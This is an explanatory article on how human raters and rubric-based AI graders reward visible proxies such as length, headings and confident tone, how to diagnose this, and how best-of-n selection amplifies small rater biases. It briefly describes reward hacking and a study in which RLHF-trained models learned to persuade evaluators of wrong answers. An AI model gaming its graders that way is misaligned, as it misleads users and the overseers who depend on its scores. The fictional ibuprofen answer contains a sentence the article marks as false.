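# Human raters who reward visible proxies, and whether revising the rubric corrects it

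## Raters, rubrics and proxies

Many decisions depend on people grading work. Teachers mark essays, panels score grant applications, and paid workers compare answers from AI language models so that developers can train the models on the results. The quality the evaluator wants, such as a correct and useful answer, is the target. Raters, the people who score or compare the work, often cannot observe the target in the time they have. They can quickly see visible features, such as how long an answer is, whether it has headings, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with them. A proxy is a visible feature, or a score built from such features, that stands in for the target. When raters reward a proxy, a system selected or trained on their grades moves towards it. A common remedy is to revise the rubric, the written list of criteria, often weighted, that raters use to score. Whether this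 works depends on what went wrong and on how one defines success.

### Two answers about ibuprofen

Someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The system gives two answers (both fictional). The short answer is two sentences: talk to your doctor or pharmacist before you take it; ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some blood-pressure medicines it can harm the kidneys. The long answer is about 300 words under five headings. It includes everything in the short answer and adds an explanation of how the drug works, advice on how to take it, a list of warning signs, and a disclaimer at each end. Under the fourth heading, it also states that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure if taken with a meal.

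The short answer is right. *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's National Health Service, lists medicines for high blood pressure among those to mention to a doctor before starting ibuprofen. In *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, ibuprofen was associated with a rise in systolic pressure in patients with hypertension of 3 mmHg compared with naproxen and 5 mmHg compared with celecoxib, both also NSAIDs. *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites a meta-analysis of over two million people, in which those who combined an NSAID with a diuretic and a renin–angiotensin drug, two common kinds of blood-pressure medicine, had about twice the risk of acute kidney injury.

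The sentence about meals is false. Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* does recommend taking ibuprofen with food, but to protect the stomach. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* attributes the danger to the kidneys to the drug's suppression of prostaglandins, which narrows the small arteries feeding the kidney's filters, and eating does not prevent this. A patient who believes the sentence might skip the talk with the doctor.

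A rater has to pick the better answer. She wants to do the job well, but she has more pairs waiting. She reads the short answer in a few seconds and finds nothing wrong with it. She finds the opening of the long answer correct too, then starts to skim. The headings cover what a patient would want to know, the disclaimers look responsible, and "with a meal" sounds familiar. She chooses the long answer because it seems more thorough.

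This can happen even when raters aren't lazy. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 paid participants compare pairs of answers on a screen that blurred the text until the mouse passed over it. Although the instructions told them to read carefully, they disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers. They earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs (twenty answers). Checking every claim costs far more. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, broke 170 AI answers into single claims and found an average of 11.3 per answer. Three professional annotators judged each claim against web pages that the team had already collected, at about $7.50 a claim, or roughly $85 an answer. About one in five of the claims that the evidence could settle was wrong. The two payments cover different work, so the ratio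 between them means little, but no plausible adjustment makes a full check affordable at crowdwork rates.

Giving raters more time would help, but perhaps less than expected. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) planted answers to the wrong question among the real ones. Raters marked the planted answers down more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But raters recruited in the same way reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found when they checked a sample themselves, and the gap was larger when the answer sounded assertive. Raters seem to misjudge medical answers too. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers.

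Some evidence points the other way. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies to medical questions and found that accuracy predicted trust better than anything else they measured. Tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects. Still, between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each piece of inaccurate advice as accurate. The example reply in the paper is three sentences long, and errors are easier to spot in a reply that short. The ibuprofen rater has the harder task of finding one false sentence among many true ones, and her mistake is likely but not inevitable.

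### How grades shape a system

A rater's bad choice spoils one comparison, but it matters more when a developer trains on thousands of such choices. Developers use grades to train a system in two main ways.

In the reward-model approach, raters see two answers to the same question and say which is better. They usually give one overall verdict, called a holistic judgement, rather than scoring separate criteria. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, that raters often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, and that developers then keep only a record of which answer won. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. The reward model then scores new answers from the system, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement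 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The record shows that the long ibuprofen answer won, but not why the rater chose it or that she skimmed. She may not have had a settled view to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in front of them. If the winning answers tend to be longer, length helps to predict the winner, and the reward model can learn this pattern. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), people preferred the longer output 62% of the time. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes how raters who like detail produce a reward model that scores longer answers higher, which in turn produces a system that writes at length.

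On the rubric route, an AI grader (a language model that scores work; papers also call it a verifier, judge or autorater) applies written criteria to each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed it partly because reward models overfit to length and formatting. In their version a strong language model, working from a reference answer, writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each question and labels each one by importance. The system under training produces sixteen answers. In the variant that scores criteria separately, the AI grader decides for each answer whether it meets each criterion, yes or no, and the score is

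$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training then favours the answers with higher scores. No rater compares answers at this stage, so everything depends on the list and on the grader's reading of it.

Here is a plausible rubric for the ibuprofen question, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues assigned to "Essential" (1.0), "Important" (0.7) and "Optional" (0.3) criteria.

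| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist first | 1.0 | met | met |
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 0.7 | met | met |
| Mentions possible harm to the kidneys | 0.7 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take the tablets | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Includes a disclaimer | 0.3 | not met | met |
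| Score | 3.3 in all | 2.4 / 3.3 = 0.73 | 3.3 / 3.3 = 1.00 |

The long answer again gets the highest score, with full marks, although this time nobody hurried. All six items on the list are presence criteria, which give credit when something appears in the answer. The list has no absence criteria, which penalise a fault or require that something not appear.

A developer can also use either kind of score without training, through best-of-*n* selection, which means producing *n* candidate answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Selecting or training for a higher score can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the answers move away from the target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a case in which training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong.

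### Three faults that look alike

A long answer can win because the rater judged the wrong thing, the rubric left something out, or the rater misapplied a criterion. The final grade looks the same in each case, but each problem needs a different fix.

In a misdirected rating, the rater responds to the wrong feature. The instructions call for the more accurate and useful answer, but the rater picks the one that looks thorough. This can happen even when the instructions are good.

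A rubric omission occurs when the list of criteria leaves out part of the target. In the table above, for example, a flawless grader would still give the long answer 1.00, because no criterion covers whether the material it adds is true. Such omissions are easy to make. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but that listing all the ways an answer can mislead is much harder.

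A criterion is misapplied when it is sound but the grader scores it wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted such errors by AI graders into three recurring patterns, all of which could occur in the ibuprofen case. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend checking with the doctor and to give the reason, a grader may award the credit for the recommendation alone. It may also treat kidney harm as stated when the answer only implies it, or accept any passage about blood pressure as a statement that ibuprofen raises it.

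Mahmoud and colleagues separate omission from misapplication by changing one thing at a time. First, they keep the rubric and the answers fixed, replace the grader with a panel of three stronger models, and count as misapplication any credit the panel unanimously refuses. Then they have strong models compare answers with and without the rubric. If the verdicts differ, the rubric is probably at fault. In their medical run, judges using the rubric mostly preferred the trained system, while judges without it mostly preferred the system as it was before training, even though a strong grader had supplied the training scores. The method can only identify faults relative to the judgment of stronger AI models, which may share the grader's blind spots.

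With human raters, a misdirected rating is hard to tell apart from a misapplied criterion. Hosking and colleagues gave their raters a list of ten specific error types, including factual error. Raters marked the planted answers to the wrong question as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of these answers had affected how they rated factuality. A rater can have the right criterion and still score it by the answer's tone. In that case, more time, sources or a rater who knows the subject may help more than better wording.

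### When a longer answer deserves its grade

Without the sentence about meals, the long answer would be accurate, and for a patient who also takes a diuretic, its list of warning signs may be more useful than everything else in either answer. A rater who preferred this version would probably be right. Length would still be a visible proxy, but here it would favour the better answer.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that in many cases people judged AI answers more complete or helpful than doctors' answers, and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. The review also calls the length double-edged, because the answers can lose concision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a detailed answer may suit one user but seem too verbose to another. Some users also ask for a long answer. For such reasons,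 *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, leaves open whether preferences should be uncorrelated with length.

Raters err when they give a visible feature more credit than its contribution to the target justifies. A rubric that marked down every long answer would cause the opposite error.

### Ways to revise a rubric

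Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields a single overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items like those in the table. A rubric revision is any change to the criteria, weights, level descriptions, examples or scoring instructions, and it may move a rubric from one of these forms to another. Six kinds cover most of what people try:

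- Adding a criterion. The ibuprofen rubric might gain an item for naming the particular blood-pressure medicines that raise the risk.
- Adding a penalty, that is, an absence criterion. "Makes no false statement about the drug" is the obvious candidate.
- Reweighting. The disclaimer could fall from 0.3 to 0.1, or to nothing.
- Describing score levels, so that a 4 out of 5 for accuracy has a stated meaning and does not depend on each rater's private scale.
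- Supplying examples, such as a polished answer with one false sentence in it and the score it should get. Chen and colleagues cite work in which representative examples brought human and AI graders closer together, while too much complexity in the rubric pushed them apart.
- Splitting an overall score into parts, so that accuracy and completeness each get a mark of their own.

The right kind of revision can still be too weak. Gunjal and colleagues give a penalty item, which they label "Pitfall", a weight of 0.9. Adding "Makes no false statement about the drug" to the table at that weight raises the total to 4.2. The short answer meets the new item and the long answer fails it, yet both score 3.3 / 4.2, or 0.79. They tie because a penalty in this scheme only withholds credit, and the three optional extras are also worth 0.9 in total. At a weight of 2.0, the short answer wins by 0.83 to 0.62.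 These scores assume that the AI grader detects the false sentence. If it doesn't, the long answer returns to 1.00 at any weight.

### What counts as correcting the problem

A developer who says a new rubric has fixed the ratings could mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim may be that scores depend less on the proxy under the new rubric. The reliance test checks this by removing the headings and disclaimers from the long answer, leaving the substance unchanged, and seeing whether the score changes less under the new rubric than under the old one. The test is easy to run and worth running, but a grader who scored at random would also pass it.

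A revised rubric is more valid if its scores track the target better. To test this, someone has to establish the target independently. A pharmacist might check a few hundred answers, for example, and the developer would then count how often the old and new scores put the better answer first. Agreement, meaning how often graders give the same scores, can't replace this test, because two hurried raters can both choose the long ibuprofen answer and both be wrong.

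Scores can pass the reliance test but fail the validity test. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a result by Bu and colleagues on two methods of removing the effect of length from a reward model. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer response. Accuracy here means agreement with annotators' choices, so if the annotators overvalued length, part of the apparent loss may have been an improvement. Determining how much would require an independent check of the answers.

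A revised rubric passes the optimisation test if a system trained or selected on its scores gives answers that are better on the target. This test is harder to pass than the validity test because the answers change. The few hundred answers a pharmacist reviews come from the system before this training, and a rubric may rank those well. Training then produces answers that nobody considered when writing the rubric, perhaps a thousand words on ibuprofen in which every statement is true and the advice to see a doctor comes near the end. To run the test, a developer has to optimise against the revised rubric and then have evaluators who do not use it judge the resulting answers. Best-of-*n* selection is an easier first check because it needs no training run, but it can only choose among answers that the present system already produces.

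## Finding which visible features the ratings reward

Before rewriting a rubric, a developer needs to know what the raters overvalue. If raters reward headings and the new rubric penalises length, the ratings may not improve. The diagnosis has three steps. The first is a regression on existing ratings, which estimates how much ratings change with a measurable feature, such as word count, among answers to the same question. This identifies features that raters may be rewarding. In the second step, the developer changes one of these features, keeps the content fixed, and has people rate both versions. This requires new ratings, but unlike the regression, it can show that the feature itself changes the rating. In the third step, the developer compares what raters say they value with what their ratings reward.

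### Regressing ratings on measured features

The comparison has to stay within a question. Medical questions may attract long answers and high ratings, while requests for a joke attract short answers and low ones. If the developer pools them, length looks valuable even if no rater cares about it. Giving each question its own baseline avoids this:

$$s_{qj} = \alpha_q + \sum_k \beta_k x_{qjk} + \varepsilon_{qj}$$

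Here $s_{qj}$ is the rating of answer $j$ to question $q$, $\alpha_q$ is the baseline for that question, and $x_{qjk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the answer. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the change in rating associated with one more unit of feature $k$ when the other measured features are equal, and $\varepsilon_{qj}$ is the part of the rating that the other terms don't account for.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran a regression of this kind on PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and AI models. The 1,396 participants first reported how much seven attributes of an answer, including factuality, helpfulness and safety, mattered to them. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 usable ratings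 of 21 models.

The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer and designed seven of them to stand for the surveyed attributes. For example, similarity in meaning between the answer and the prompt stood for helpfulness, and the number of cautionary phrases stood for safety. The other five had no counterpart in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers. The regression also included a separate baseline for each model and each position on the screen, so that length would not appear to be rewarded merely because a popular model wrote long answers.

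| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation | Counterpart in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | none |
| Closeness to the prompt | +3.69 | helpfulness |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | none |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | none |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | +1.58 | fluency |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 | safety |

Length had the largest coefficient. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much as the seven that represented its attributes. Model and screen position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven survey-based features raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from something other than these twelve features. The best and worst answers in a conversation were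 typically 52 points apart, so 5.56 points would rarely lift a bad answer above a good one, but could easily decide between two good ones.

The coefficient also varied with the situation. It was 1.84 in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model. In opening turns, it was higher for longer prompts and for controversial topics. A single figure for length bias averages over differences like these, so developers should at least run the regression separately for each type of question.

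These ratings date from late 2023, so they are out of date for current systems. The median answer was 57 words, and about one in eight answers stopped mid-sentence because the data collection capped their length. When answers are that short, another thirty words may well contain something the user needed. Raters who saw 300-word answers might value extra length much less, or even dislike it.

A regression can also show what raters undervalue. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 outputs and another group score the same outputs for overall quality, then regressed the scores on the marked errors. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. Part of that gap may come from the marking, since crowdworkers recognise refusals easily but often miss factual errors, and unreliable marks pull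 a coefficient towards zero. Either way, factual errors would have too little influence on a system trained on those scores.

### Discovering features nobody listed

The PRISM regression could only find features that someone had thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding candidate features automatically. For each pair of competing answers, the method subtracts one answer's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few features, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to any one pair.

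Next, a language model reads five pairs in which one of these differences is strong and describes the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A second language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't match the network's values. Finally, they regress raters' choices on each remaining feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

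On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, even at equal length. Refusals had a win rate 31 points lower. Other preferences reversed between datasets. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, while PRISM participants disfavoured definitive opinions by 8 points and preferred a neutral, formal tone. Biases found in someone else's raters are therefore only hypotheses about one's own.

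Movva and colleagues also separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in every pair have headings, a developer can't tell from the ratings whether raters like headings. This is a risk when one model writes all the candidate answers in the same style. A developer who finds that formatting has no effect on the ratings should first check that the formatting varied.

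The discovered features predict choices reasonably well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features helpful. But Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a statement is true. The developer in the ibuprofen case could use their method to learn that raters like headings, but probably not to learn that the raters had missed the false sentence about meals.

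*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preference data into written principles that a person can inspect for bias. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead sorts a reward model's internal features by whether they rise or fall with human preference. All these methods find correlations. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices, so a correlation that is harmless in the ratings may still cause problems in training.

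### Why a correlation with length does not prove bias

A longer answer sometimes deserves its higher grade, so a positive length coefficient may mean that raters are rewarding content rather than length. The two are hard to separate in student essays. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) used 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils, each with a single human score from 1 to 6. The scores correlated 0.71 with word count, so length alone could account for about half of their variation. Scores from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight AI model, correlated only 0.47 with word count, and Kucia and colleagues conclude that the human raters tended to conflate length with quality.

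The raters may have rewarded length, but these correlations can't establish it. Pupils who write well and have more to say tend to write more, so even a perfect rater's scores would correlate substantially with length. The model's lower correlation is a poor benchmark because its scores agreed only moderately with the human ones, and random error in scores weakens their correlation with anything, including length. In two other essay collections, where human raters scored separate traits, the scores correlated only 0.37 and 0.18 with length. Differences in the writers and tasks, as well as the trait-by-trait scoring, could explain these lower correlations.

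A correlation can even disappear when one compares the same scores another way. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, in most cases against an official answer or scoring criteria. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader.

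Comparing the two models gave a different result. One wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, yet they averaged 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. The terser model's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, with almost no change in length. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, the answer that covers more of the criteria is both longer and better. Much of the difference in length between the two models is style, and the graders gave no credit for it.

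That explanation is plausible, but the comparison between writers is also weak, because it covers only two models. If the wordier model's answers were slightly worse, a preference for length could have raised their scores to match the other model's, and no human marker scored the answers independently. The graders were also AI models, and most of the time they had an official answer to grade against, which a person rating a chatbot usually lacks. Lin's results show that a strong correlation within questions is compatible with unbiased grading, but not that human raters are free of length bias.

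The developer can improve the regression by adding a measure of the target. For example, a pharmacist could count the correct, useful points and the errors in a sample of ibuprofen answers. The length coefficient would then measure how ratings vary with length among answers the pharmacist considers equally good, so any remaining association would be stronger evidence that raters reward length itself. It might still reflect some merit the pharmacist didn't count, such as a clearer explanation. To rule that out, the developer has to change the length and keep everything else the same.

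### Editing one feature at a time

An edited-pair test uses the same kind of edit as the reliance test to produce two versions of a text that differ in one visible feature. Someone who knows the subject should confirm that the edit didn't add or remove any claims. Each rater should then score only one version, assigned at random, because a rater who sees both may guess the purpose of the test.

One example comes from peer review at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. For *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care not to improve it. They opened each text box by repeating its heading as a sentence, copied the reviewer's summary into other sections, such as strengths and weaknesses, and spelled out the text of the multiple-choice questions. The 458 evaluators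 had reviewed or meta-reviewed other papers and had not seen the originals, so they couldn't recognise the padding.

The padding raised the scores. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), the preprint of the same study, lists "uselessly elongated review bias" first among its main findings. This is stronger evidence than any of the correlations above, because the researchers added the length themselves, with no useful content. The evaluators favored the padded reviews even though they had expertise in the subject and write reviews themselves. The result rests on only ten reviews, though, and a large number of evaluators can't make up for that. Other kinds of padding might have a smaller effect or none.

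Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive answers. They tested five AI models from 2023, using hidden instructions to make them respond either with caution and uncertainty or with authority. They also instructed the models to use simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs in all. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was. The assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores.

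A new instruction makes a model write a new answer, so the content changed along with the tone and these were not true edited pairs. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the real error rate. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters who penalise a hesitant tone in this way are penalising some of the more accurate answers.

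With complex language, the crowdworkers made the opposite mistake, overlooking a visible feature that would have helped them in this sample. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates didn't change with complexity.

Hosking and colleagues concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The main analysis excludes refusals, so its cautious answers are a selected group. A developer repeating the test could avoid both problems by changing the tone of an existing answer and asking a specialist who doesn't know the hypothesis to compare the two versions claim by claim.

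Testing whether raters reward agreement with the user requires a different edit, because agreement depends on the user's opinion as well as on the answer. The tester can keep the answer the same and change the opinion in the question. In one version the person with the sore knee is fairly sure that ibuprofen is harmless, and in the other she suspects that it isn't. A rater scoring only accuracy should give the answer the same mark both times. The standard source on raters' preference for agreement is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) by Sharma and colleagues, which also dates from the 2023 generation of models. Sharma and colleagues found that people prefer answers that agree with them and, as Hosking and colleagues note, that optimising a model for such preferences can sacrifice truthfulness.

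The edits themselves can distort the result. Padding makes an answer repetitive, and raters who dislike repetition may mark it down even if they like long answers, so the test can understate the bias. Cutting a long answer may remove something useful, so the test can overstate the bias. Running the test both ways gives some idea of the range. To check whether formatting hides mistakes, the tester could keep the false sentence about meals in both a formatted and a plain version of the long ibuprofen answer. If it does, more raters will notice the error in the plain version.

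### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a health service collects ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale and finds, using a regression, that each extra 100 words goes with 6 more points. A writer takes 400 answers and adds about 100 words to each by restating what is already there. A pharmacist confirms that no claim has changed. Separate groups of raters then score the two sets. The originals average 68 points and the padded versions 71.

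The words alone are worth 3 points, half of what the regression suggested. The regression estimate mixes two effects:

$$\beta_{\text{regression}} = \beta_{\text{words}} + \gamma\delta$$

Here $\beta_{\text{words}}$ is the effect of 100 words that add nothing, $\delta$ is the number of extra useful facts that usually come with 100 more words, and $\gamma$ is the number of points raters give for each fact. Suppose $\beta_{\text{words}} = 3$, 100 more words usually come with 1.5 useful facts, and raters give 2 points for each fact. Then $\gamma\delta = 3$, and the regression returns $3 + 3 = 6$.

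More pairs give a more precise estimate. If the difference between padded and original scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, 400 pairs give a standard error of $15/\sqrt{400} = 0.75$ points and a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.5, which excludes both 0 and 6. With 100 pairs, the interval would run from almost 0 to almost 6, so the health service would have learned very little.

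If the service had trusted the regression and deducted 6 points for every 100 words, it would have removed the bias but also taken away another 3 points that raters gave longer answers for their content. Those 3 points may not all have been deserved, because raters also give credit for content that looks useful but is false. Testing with padding can't detect this, since the padding makes no new claims. The service would have to plant errors in answers and see whether raters catch them.

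### Comparing what raters say with what they reward

Asking raters what they value is easier, but it may not reveal which features they reward. In PRISM, participants gave the highest importance to helpfulness, at 89.6 out of 100, and factuality, at 88.7. They gave safety 80.5, yet cautious phrases made almost no difference to their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether participants who cared more about an attribute also gave more credit to the text feature that stood for it. They found no reliable sign of this on average, with extra credit of 0.09 points and a standard error of 0.08.

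This could mean that people don't know what they want, or that the text features were poor measures of the attributes. The data give some support to the second explanation. The researchers measured factuality by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual and informative participants considered an answer. Length was more closely related to that impression than any other feature the researchers measured.

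The researchers then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each answer. This time, people's stated priorities matched their ratings. For example, people who cared more about factuality gave relatively higher ratings to answers from models that others perceived as factual. Across the seven attributes, this difference averaged 0.93 points (standard error 0.23).

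Raters seem to reward the qualities they say they value when they perceive them, and they tend to perceive more of them in longer answers. If so, telling raters to care more about factuality may achieve little, because they already care. They may need a better way to recognise it. However, the associations are small, and nobody checked the answers against the facts. The survey item also covered answers that are "factual and informative", and longer answers may really have been more informative.

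Asking raters concrete questions looks more promising than asking abstract ones. The researchers used word-matching rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in participants' written comments. They detected at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and for a longer answer from 24%, although the rules missed most indirect requests. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less credit. Moving from requests in none of those conversations to requests in all of them was associated with a drop of 6.16 points in the length coefficient, slightly more than the average coefficient. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative priorities people stated in the survey added no detectable information about how they weighted length. A developer could therefore ask raters directly about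 length and formatting, though Chen, Zheng and Zhu present this as something to test.

Asking raters why they chose an answer helps less. In PRISM, the reasons people gave closely followed their impression of the answer but had little to do with its measured features, including length. Movva and colleagues got somewhat better results from written explanations in another dataset. Of these, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features their method had found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from those that did not apply. Many of their features describe content, such as practical steps instead of general advice, and people may find these easier to name than the effect of an answer's length on their choice.

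Even good evidence about a group of raters may reveal little about any one of them. PRISM participants differed a great deal in how much credit they gave to length, with an average weight of 0.23 on a common scale and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. But when Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations separately, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the features. A developer who dismissed the apparently length-biased raters after six conversations each would be choosing whom to dismiss almost at random.

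## How selection enlarges a small rater bias

A rater who slightly overvalues length will still choose the better of two answers most of the time. But over many choices, the bias accumulates, while random mistakes partly cancel out.

### A simple model of best-of-*n* selection

Suppose each answer has a quality $Q$ and a length $L$, both measured in standard deviations from the average answer, and the rater's score is

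$$S = Q + bL$$

The number $b$ is her bias, meaning that she treats one extra standard deviation of length as worth $b$ standard deviations of quality. We also assume that $Q$ and $L$ are independent and normally distributed (bell curves). Because they are independent, long answers are no better on average than short ones, and all the credit for length is undeserved.

With $b = 0.5$, a rater comparing two random answers picks the better one 85% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time. The second figure is close to the 62% in AlpacaFarm, though raters there may have had good reason to prefer some of the longer outputs.

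Now the developer uses best-of-*n* selection. The variance of $S$ is $1 + b^2$, so the winning score averages $m\sqrt{1+b^2}$, where $m$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. For an answer with score $S$, the expected quality and length are

$$E[Q \mid S] = \frac{S}{1+b^2}, \qquad E[L \mid S] = \frac{bS}{1+b^2}$$

Putting the average winning score into these expressions gives the gains from selection:

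$$\text{gain in } Q = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \text{gain in } L = \frac{mb}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

For $n = 16$, $m$ is about 1.77. With $b = 0.5$, selection raises quality by 1.58 and length by 0.79. An unbiased rater would have raised quality by 1.77, so the bias reduces the gain by only 0.19. But the typical winner is longer than about 79% of the answers the system normally writes.

Whether that matters depends on what length does to the reader. Suppose the true value of an answer is $Q - cL$, where $c$ is the harm from one extra standard deviation of length, perhaps because patients stop reading before the warning about their kidneys. The change in true value is then

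$$\frac{m(1-bc)}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

Selection helps if $bc$ is below 1 and does harm if it is above 1. With $b = 0.5$, selection does harm only if length is very harmful ($c$ above 2). With $b = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, best-of-16 selection raises quality by 0.98 and length by 1.47, a net loss of about 0.49 compared with picking an answer at random.

| Candidates | $m$ | Quality gain ($b = 0.5$) | Length gain ($b = 0.5$) | Change in true value ($b = 1.5$, $c = 1$) |
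|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 | −0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.12 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.45 | −0.90 |

In this model, the number of candidates changes the size of the effect but never its sign, so selection that helps with a few candidates also helps with many.

Training can lengthen answers more than a single selection does. If a developer trains the system to write like the winners, the next round starts from longer answers. If the spread of answers and the rater's bias stayed the same, five rounds of best-of-16 would add almost four standard deviations of length. They would also add almost eight standard deviations of quality, which is hard to believe.

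### Ceilings and rare large errors

An answer about ibuprofen can keep getting longer after it is correct and contains everything the patient needs, but it can't get much better. Suppose quality is capped at one standard deviation above its uncapped average. Among 1,000 candidates, roughly 159 then tie for the highest quality, and the winner is usually the longest of them. With $b = 0.5$, the winner is about 2.8 standard deviations longer than average, compared with 1.45 without the cap.

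The ceiling can turn a useful score into a harmful one. If $c = 0.5$, then $bc$ is only 0.25, so selection would always help without a ceiling. With the ceiling, choosing the better-scoring of two answers raises true value by about 0.3, but choosing the best-scoring of 1,000 lowers it by almost 0.4. A developer who tried only light selection would see an improvement and might reasonably expect more selection to help more.

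Rare large errors also make heavy selection riskier. Suppose a rater has no length bias but gives one answer in a thousand an undeserved bonus of ten standard deviations, perhaps because it cites an invented study that she believes. Such an answer seldom appears among 16 candidates, so the average quality gain is 1.74, compared with 1.77 for an accurate rater. Among 1,000 candidates, at least one such answer appears 63% of the time, and one of them wins. The average gain drops to 1.37, compared with 3.24 for an accurate rater. Errors have a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the tail is heavy enough (a power law, for example), the quality gain shrinks to zero as the number of candidates grows, because the winner of a very large field is the answer with the largest error.

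### Over-optimised reward models

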